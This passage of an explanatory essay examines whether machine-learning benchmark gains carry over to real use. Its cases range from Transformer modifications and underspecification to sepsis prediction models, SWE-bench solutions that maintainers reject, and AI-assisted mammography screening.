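A gain can also disappear when another team implements the same idea in different software. Researchers have proposed many improvements to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, but few came into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implemented dozens of them in one shared codebase. They tested each on several language tasks, including translation and summarising, and kept the hyperparameters the same.

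Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or made results worse. Those that helped were mostly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas that researchers had first developed in the same codebase. One small adjustment, SwiGLU, which uses a different formula inside each layer, raised the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks from 71.7 to 76.0 without slowing the model down.

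Narang and colleagues considered several explanations. One was that they had programmed the ideas badly, so they contacted the inventors of 12 of them, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Another was that the fixed hyperparameters had put the new ideas at a disadvantage. They tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and reduced its error measure from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer had reached 2.182 without this tuning. They also argue that a useful change should work without special tuning.

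That argument is only partly convincing. Wen and colleagues' tests of training optimisers showed that a shared setting can handicap a good method, but one idea working after tuning doesn't show that the others would too. Somebody who wants to add an idea to existing software would like it to work with the existing settings, and most of the ideas failed that test.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one. Only two were significantly better than the baseline after a correction for the number of tests, while five were significantly worse. One of the two better changes then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds.

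Even the gain from Softpick, the remaining winner, is less certain than it looks. Softpick raised the average score on 12 tasks by 0.9 points, but Zhao and colleagues estimated the normal variation from only three baseline runs. A test that accounts for the small number of runs, using three runs of each model, gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19, the number of changes, gives 0.10, which is above the usual threshold.

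Zhao and colleagues also found that the choice of measure mattered. A change called sigmoid attention made the model only 2.4% worse at predicting text but lowered its accuracy on the 12 tasks by 16 points. A researcher who had measured only text prediction, which takes less compute, could have thought the change nearly harmless.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained with the same method can have nearly equal test scores but behave very differently when conditions change. Sometimes the models differed only in their random seeds. The examples came from several fields, including image recognition, medical imaging and language.

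This can happen because the benchmark gives a model more than one way to be right. Suppose that each tomato leaf has spots ($a = 1$) or none ($a = -1$), and that spots always mean disease. Suppose also that the pathologists photographed every diseased leaf on a dark table ($b = 1$) and every healthy one on a light table ($b = -1$). A model that predicts disease whenever

$$wa + (1-w)b > 0$$

will be right every time, whatever the value of $w$ between 0 and 1, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal. One seed might lead to $w = 0.9$ and another to $w = 0.1$. On a farm where the table has nothing to do with disease, the first model will still be right every time, while the second will follow the table and be right about half the time.

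Testing on more photographs from the original source won't show the difference between the two models. Neither will retraining with new seeds, if the team scores every run on the same test set. The scores will agree closely and make the method look more dependable than it is.

This is compatible with the results on the new ImageNet test set, where models with similar old scores generally got similar new ones, because Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything about the photographs the same. Scores can differ more when something changes that only some of the models relied on, such as the table, the camera or the weather. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing for the particular changes a model is likely to meet in use. The Veinwise team could train ten models and score each one separately on every new farm. If all ten get 92.5% on the benchmark but anywhere from 78% to 90% on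 a new farm, a grower who downloads one of them can't tell where in that range it will fall.

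## Whether a benchmark gain is worth anything in use

A benchmark score counts correct answers without measuring what difference they make to the user. A gain can therefore be real, be reproduced by others and hold on new data, yet not be worth the effort of adopting the new method.

### What half a percentage point is worth

The same benchmark gain can be worth much more to one company than to another, depending on what an error costs. If a company makes a million decisions a year, a new method with an error rate 0.5 percentage points lower avoids 5,000 errors a year. That is worth $500 if each error shows a shopper an irrelevant advertisement and costs the company ten cents, but $500,000 if each error sends a machine part to the wrong city and costs $100.

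Those sums leave out the cost of switching. Let $N$ be the number of decisions a year, $\Delta$ the fall in the error rate, $c$ the cost of one error, $m$ the extra yearly cost of running and maintaining the new method, $A$ the one-off cost of adopting it and $T$ the number of years it stays in use. Its practical value is

$$V = T(N\Delta c - m) - A.$$

If adoption costs $100,000 and maintenance adds $50,000 a year, then over three years the advertiser loses $248,500 and the parts company gains $1.25 million. The new method breaks even when an error costs about $17.

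An error rate counts all errors equally, even when some cost more than others. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and a missed case costs $100. The old method gives 40,000 false alarms and misses 10,000 cases, at a total cost of $1,040,000. The new one gives 33,000 false alarms and misses 12,000 cases. Its error rate is half a percentage point lower, but its errors cost $1,233,000. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand complains that most comparisons of such methods assume equal costs, which he suspects is rarely appropriate.

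Researchers often don't know how serious each kind of error is, and this differs between users. That doesn't always matter, since a method that produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives is better however serious each is. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) describes a way to compare methods when the seriousness of each error and the share of positive cases are unknown, and calls it an important exception to Hand's scepticism about small gains.

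### How much simple methods leave to gain

Hand argues that most of the progress in classification, the task of sorting things into categories, comes from the first simple model. Later and cleverer models work on what is left. To measure this, he took ten datasets at random and found the lowest error rate that anyone had published for each, $m_T$. He compared it with the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, $m_L$, a very old method that separates categories with a straight boundary, and with that of always guessing the commonest category, $m_0$. The share of the attainable improvement that the linear method achieves is

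$$\frac{m_0 - m_L}{m_0 - m_T}.$$

It was at least 85% on all ten datasets. The table gives five of them.

| Dataset | Commonest category | Linear method | Best published | Share achieved | Linear errors per error of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Splice | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
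| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Another statistician, Jerome Friedman (2006), bases his reply on the last column. On six of the ten datasets, the linear method makes at least 45% more errors than the best method. In *Comment*, he points out that if a machine for reading postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. He had never seen a problem in which costs followed Hand's ratio.

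Friedman is right about the ratio, but dividing a method's errors by the best method's errors doesn't measure value either. By the formula above, value depends on the difference between the error rates. On the segmentation data, that difference is 6.9 points, or 69,000 errors in a million decisions. Many users would pay to avoid those errors, even though the linear method had already achieved 91% of the possible improvement. On the Pima data, the difference is 2.3 points, and part of that may be luck, because Hand compared one method with the best of many.

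Hand's better argument is that small differences may vanish by the time anyone uses the model. He had records of 92,258 people who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear model and a more complex decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on later customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank can't know who has repaid a two-year loan until two years have passed, and by then it would be considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so it would start using the tree just as the tree's advantage was wearing off.

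Hand expects such changes to harm complex models more because these models fit fine details, which are less likely to last. Definitions change too. A bank may count customers as defaulting when they are three months behind, then decide four months is more useful.

Friedman agrees that these problems are real and that academics tend to overlook them, but he denies that old methods are safer. Most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data, and a user who expects conditions to change can tighten that limit. He adds that conditions shift less in science and engineering than in banking. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agrees that there have been substantial advances and that counting errors may be sensible for postal codes, where little changes over time. He maintains only that progress is smaller than people imagine.

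That modest conclusion holds up well for the kind of data Hand studied, mostly tables of measurements with a few dozen columns. It does not extend to photographs or ordinary text, where the complex systems Donoho describes now routinely do what seemed out of reach ten years earlier.

### Research cut off from the problems it cites

Authors could estimate what a benchmark gain from their own method is worth in use, but they rarely do. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined how 152 papers from ICML 2011 used data. Of the 148 that had experiments, 55 used datasets from a popular archive at the University of California, Irvine, and 34 used only that archive or artificial data. One of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from.

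The archive's best-known datasets include measurements of irises and mushrooms. Wagstaff notes that "legions of researchers" competed to classify them, with no apparent effect on botany or the study of fungi. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. Many papers averaged accuracy over both datasets, and that average is meaningless to either user.

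Wagstaff blames incentives more than individuals. To help anybody, researchers have to find a suitable problem, collect data, choose and test a method, interpret the results with people who know the subject, and persuade those people to adopt the method. Conferences mostly published work on choosing and testing methods. Reviewers did not ask which errors were common or whether an improvement would matter, so authors had no reason to find out. Wagstaff suggested that subject experts write short comments to accompany new methods. Wagstaff also set machine learning researchers six challenges, including saving $100 million through better decisions and saving a life through a diagnosis.

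The survey is old, covers a single conference and depends on one reader's judgement of what counts as interpretation. It shows that readers of those papers could have learned little about the methods' practical value, but not that the methods were useless, since others may have put them to use later. One of Wagstaff's examples of good practice shows how much work can remain after publication. A team working with doctors built a system to detect babies short of oxygen during birth. It could have caught half the cases early enough to intervene, with false alarms in 7.5% of healthy births, but the team was still working on clinical trials.

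### Construct validity

Wagstaff's critics could say that benchmarks now test abilities that people obviously want, such as reasoning or writing programs, rather than the classification of irises. These raise the question of whether a benchmark measures the ability in its title. Psychologists call this construct validity, because an ability such as intelligence is a construct, something they have to infer from a test rather than measure directly, as they would height.

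If every photograph in Veinwise's benchmark for identifying tomato diseases shows a single leaf with obvious symptoms, the benchmark measures how well a model names diseases that a grower can already see. A model could score 100% and be no help in spotting disease early. More photographs of the same kind, new random seeds or a cleaner train-test split would not fix this.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks ensure that their tests measure what they are meant to. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the claims its creators made.

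About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark did measure the intended ability, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

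Questions from the AIME mathematics competition, used as a benchmark, have convenient numbers because contestants may not use calculators. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle awkward numbers. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has a different weakness, because a wrong answer can come from misreading the story, faulty reasoning or bad arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics and object mainly to treating its results as evidence of "logical reasoning".

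The review has limits. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The review didn't cover companies' own benchmarks, which they often release without peer review. A paper that doesn't discuss validity may still describe a valid test.

Researchers can also check validity with the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard requirements. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. A simple model of this writes the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ as

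$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If four mathematics benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders, they can't all be measuring mathematical ability. Agreement is weaker evidence, since four benchmarks made from competition questions could agree perfectly and all be poor guides to an engineer's calculations. To find out about that, somebody has to observe the engineer.

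### Models in hospitals

Medicine has more of these observations than most fields. In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans or predict how ill a patient would become. The reported accuracies for X-rays ran from 88% to 99%. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, read 319 of these papers in full and kept the 61 that described their methods well enough to judge. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. (The final version, from 2021, covers 62 studies and reaches the same conclusion.)

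Several papers used scans of children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One team tested on what it thought was outside data, but that dataset contained the images used for training. Roberts and colleagues judged 54 papers to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

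Nobody tested these models on patients for the review, so it showed only that the papers gave no good reason to use them. One or two may have worked, but a hospital choosing a model during a pandemic had no way to tell which.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which raises an alert when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released it in 2018. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on the measure used in the civil-war studies, where guessing scores 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results varied between sites from 0.47 to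 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, an earlier study of admitted patients, reports that at the usual alert settings the model caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were right.

One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the alert could give them no new information.

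Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, about as good as Epic had reported or better. The first version was a form of logistic regression, while the second uses boosted decision trees, one of the modern methods Friedman had defended. However, Epic also changed other things, and each site adjusted the model to its own patients.

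To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. Out of 10,000 MetroHealth visits, about 180 involve sepsis, and the model catches 108 of them. It also wrongly flags 393 (4%) of the other 9,820, so only about one flag in five is right. In Oregon the model wrongly flags 12% of visits without sepsis, but it has 640 cases to find. A hospital that chose between models by AUC alone would not know how many false alarms its nurses would have to deal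 with.

Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. When the second version was right, it typically warned staff 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which could be enough time to help. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the warnings helped, and they say that the model's effect on deaths needs more research. The definition of sepsis may also make the model look slightly better than it is. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. But the sites recorded no more sepsis than before, which suggests that this effect was small.

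### Code that passes its tests

A software benchmark can measure only part of what users want. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from real open-source projects and counts an AI agent's solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide what code goes into it, expect more than passing tests because they have to maintain the code afterwards.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed solutions by five models to 95 of the problems. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each solution. As a check, they also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

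Before this adjustment, approval rates were 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores. After it, they were still 24 points below on average, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

Three of the models had nearly equal benchmark results, with 60, 61 and 63 solutions passing. But maintainers found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially worse than that of the other two, both Claude models. A company choosing among them by benchmark score would have missed this difference.

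METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and try again, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. METR found weak evidence that approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at the models that had been the best of their time.

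The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. METR had maintainers review solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one of those problems. In METR's sample, then, the benchmark's errors overwhelmingly favoured the models.

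Approval is closer to practical value than a test score is, but it doesn't show whether the agent saved anybody time. METR studied this in early 2025 and found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided. Those models are long out of date, so the finding is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good example of high benchmark scores coinciding with negative practical value.

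### A trial that measured value directly

The most direct way to learn what a system is worth is to use it for a randomly chosen group of people and compare them with the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports such a trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

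The researchers then tracked which cancers were diagnosed before the women's next screening. These interval cancers matter because they include the ones that screening missed. Radiologists with AI had detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the work of reading images by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

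Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. This makes the rise in detection harder to interpret than it looks. If $D$ is the number of cancers found at screening and $I$ is the number of interval cancers, the detection rate is

$$\frac{D}{D+I}.$$

The rate can rise because interval cancers ($I$) fall or because cancers found at screening ($D$) increase. The published percentages imply that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. That would have raised the rate from 73.8% to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. Some of the additional cancers were probably dangerous, and doctors could now treat them earlier. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

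The trial did not show that fewer women died, which would take many more years to establish. It also tested only one AI system in one country, so a hospital elsewhere with fewer experienced radiologists might get different results. But it helps a hospital decide whether to adopt the system much better than a benchmark could, because it tested the AI together with radiologists, as a hospital would use it. Saving radiologists' time is also valuable even if the AI finds no additional cancers that matter.

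Few methods could justify a trial of this size, and it would be absurd to demand one from every paper. But most authors could do the calculation at the start of this section, and many would find that no plausible result could make their gain worthwhile in practice.

### The case for benchmark-driven research

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of these criticisms. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt lists the usual complaints, including that results don't carry over to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks benchmarks have been the main driver of progress, and that the puzzle is why. Machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet and used them repeatedly, despite statisticians' advice to lock them away, and still got better models.

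Hardt argues that model rankings carry over to other data even though scores don't. The strongest evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could, using noisy material from the web and matching only its size. When they trained the important ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark is a tool for choosing between methods, and critics who complain about misleading scores are expecting it to predict scores on other data, which it could never do.

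This is a good reason to choose the better of two designs. It doesn't help someone decide whether to replace a system that already works, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one design is than another. The difference can be tiny, as Fang and colleagues found with cassava leaves.

Hardt also warns that rankings have become less dependable for language models. Some models have had more training on the test material than others, and he would correct this by giving every model the same training before the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change which model comes first. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, and the benchmark adds up their places, with the lowest total winning. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. If two more models are added that are poor at the first two tasks but come between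 B and A on the third, A has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B still has 5, so B wins even though neither A nor B has changed.

Replacing fixed benchmarks would not necessarily help. Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds on a benchmark that keeps adding questions the latest models get wrong, which is one proposed replacement (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*).

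Donoho credits the field's speed to shared data, shared code and open contests, and supports this with cases where one of the three is missing. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a leaderboard, but competitors did not generally share code, so they could not build on one another's programs. Medical researchers often can't share patients' data, so outsiders can't take part.

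It is hard to tell how much of the progress these habits explain, because money and computing power increased at the same time. Donoho mentions billions of dollars in salaries and computing, and thinks other methods might have done as well with the same investment. He also admits that random tweaks can win a close contest through noise, and relies on the community to sort out which advances are real. The community does so eventually, but the bad baseline in metric learning went uncorrected for four years.

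Small gains can also add up. If each of 20 successive methods removes 5% of the remaining errors, the error rate falls to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its starting value. No single step would be worth adopting, but a user can skip the first 19 and switch once, to the last. This is probably the best answer to the calculation at the start of this section, which judged each gain alone. But it holds only if the gains are real. If half of them are noise or come from weak baselines, the error rate falls only to 60% of its starting value. In metric learning, most of the reported gains disappeared once Musgrave and colleagues tuned every method equally.

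Friedman argues instead that most new methods are soon forgotten, but a few are useful enough to justify the search. In 2006 he named boosting as one of the few, and its later use in the sepsis model and elsewhere suggests that he chose well. If a thousand papers cost $100,000 each, one method that saves $200 million would more than repay the $100 million total. This is a reason to fund the field, but not to adopt any particular method. It also assumes that people can identify the useful methods. Narang and colleagues had to rebuild dozens of changes to the Transformer to find the few worth having, and every unreliable comparison makes that search more expensive.

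A paper can also be useful for what it teaches. Britz points out that neural networks worked poorly for a long time, and that researchers might have discovered their potential sooner if careers had not depended on good results. He worries that strict standards would discourage such bold ideas. A paper that explains why a popular method fails may save others months of work, even if it doesn't improve any score.

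That is a fair reason not to demand practical value from every paper, but it does not lower the standard of evidence. A badly tuned baseline can lead readers to believe, falsely, that neural recommenders beat simple ones. Authors who justify their work by its uses also can't rely on this defence. If the Veinwise paper begins with the harvests that growers lose to disease, its readers can reasonably expect an estimate of how much of that loss a gain of 1.5 percentage points would prevent.
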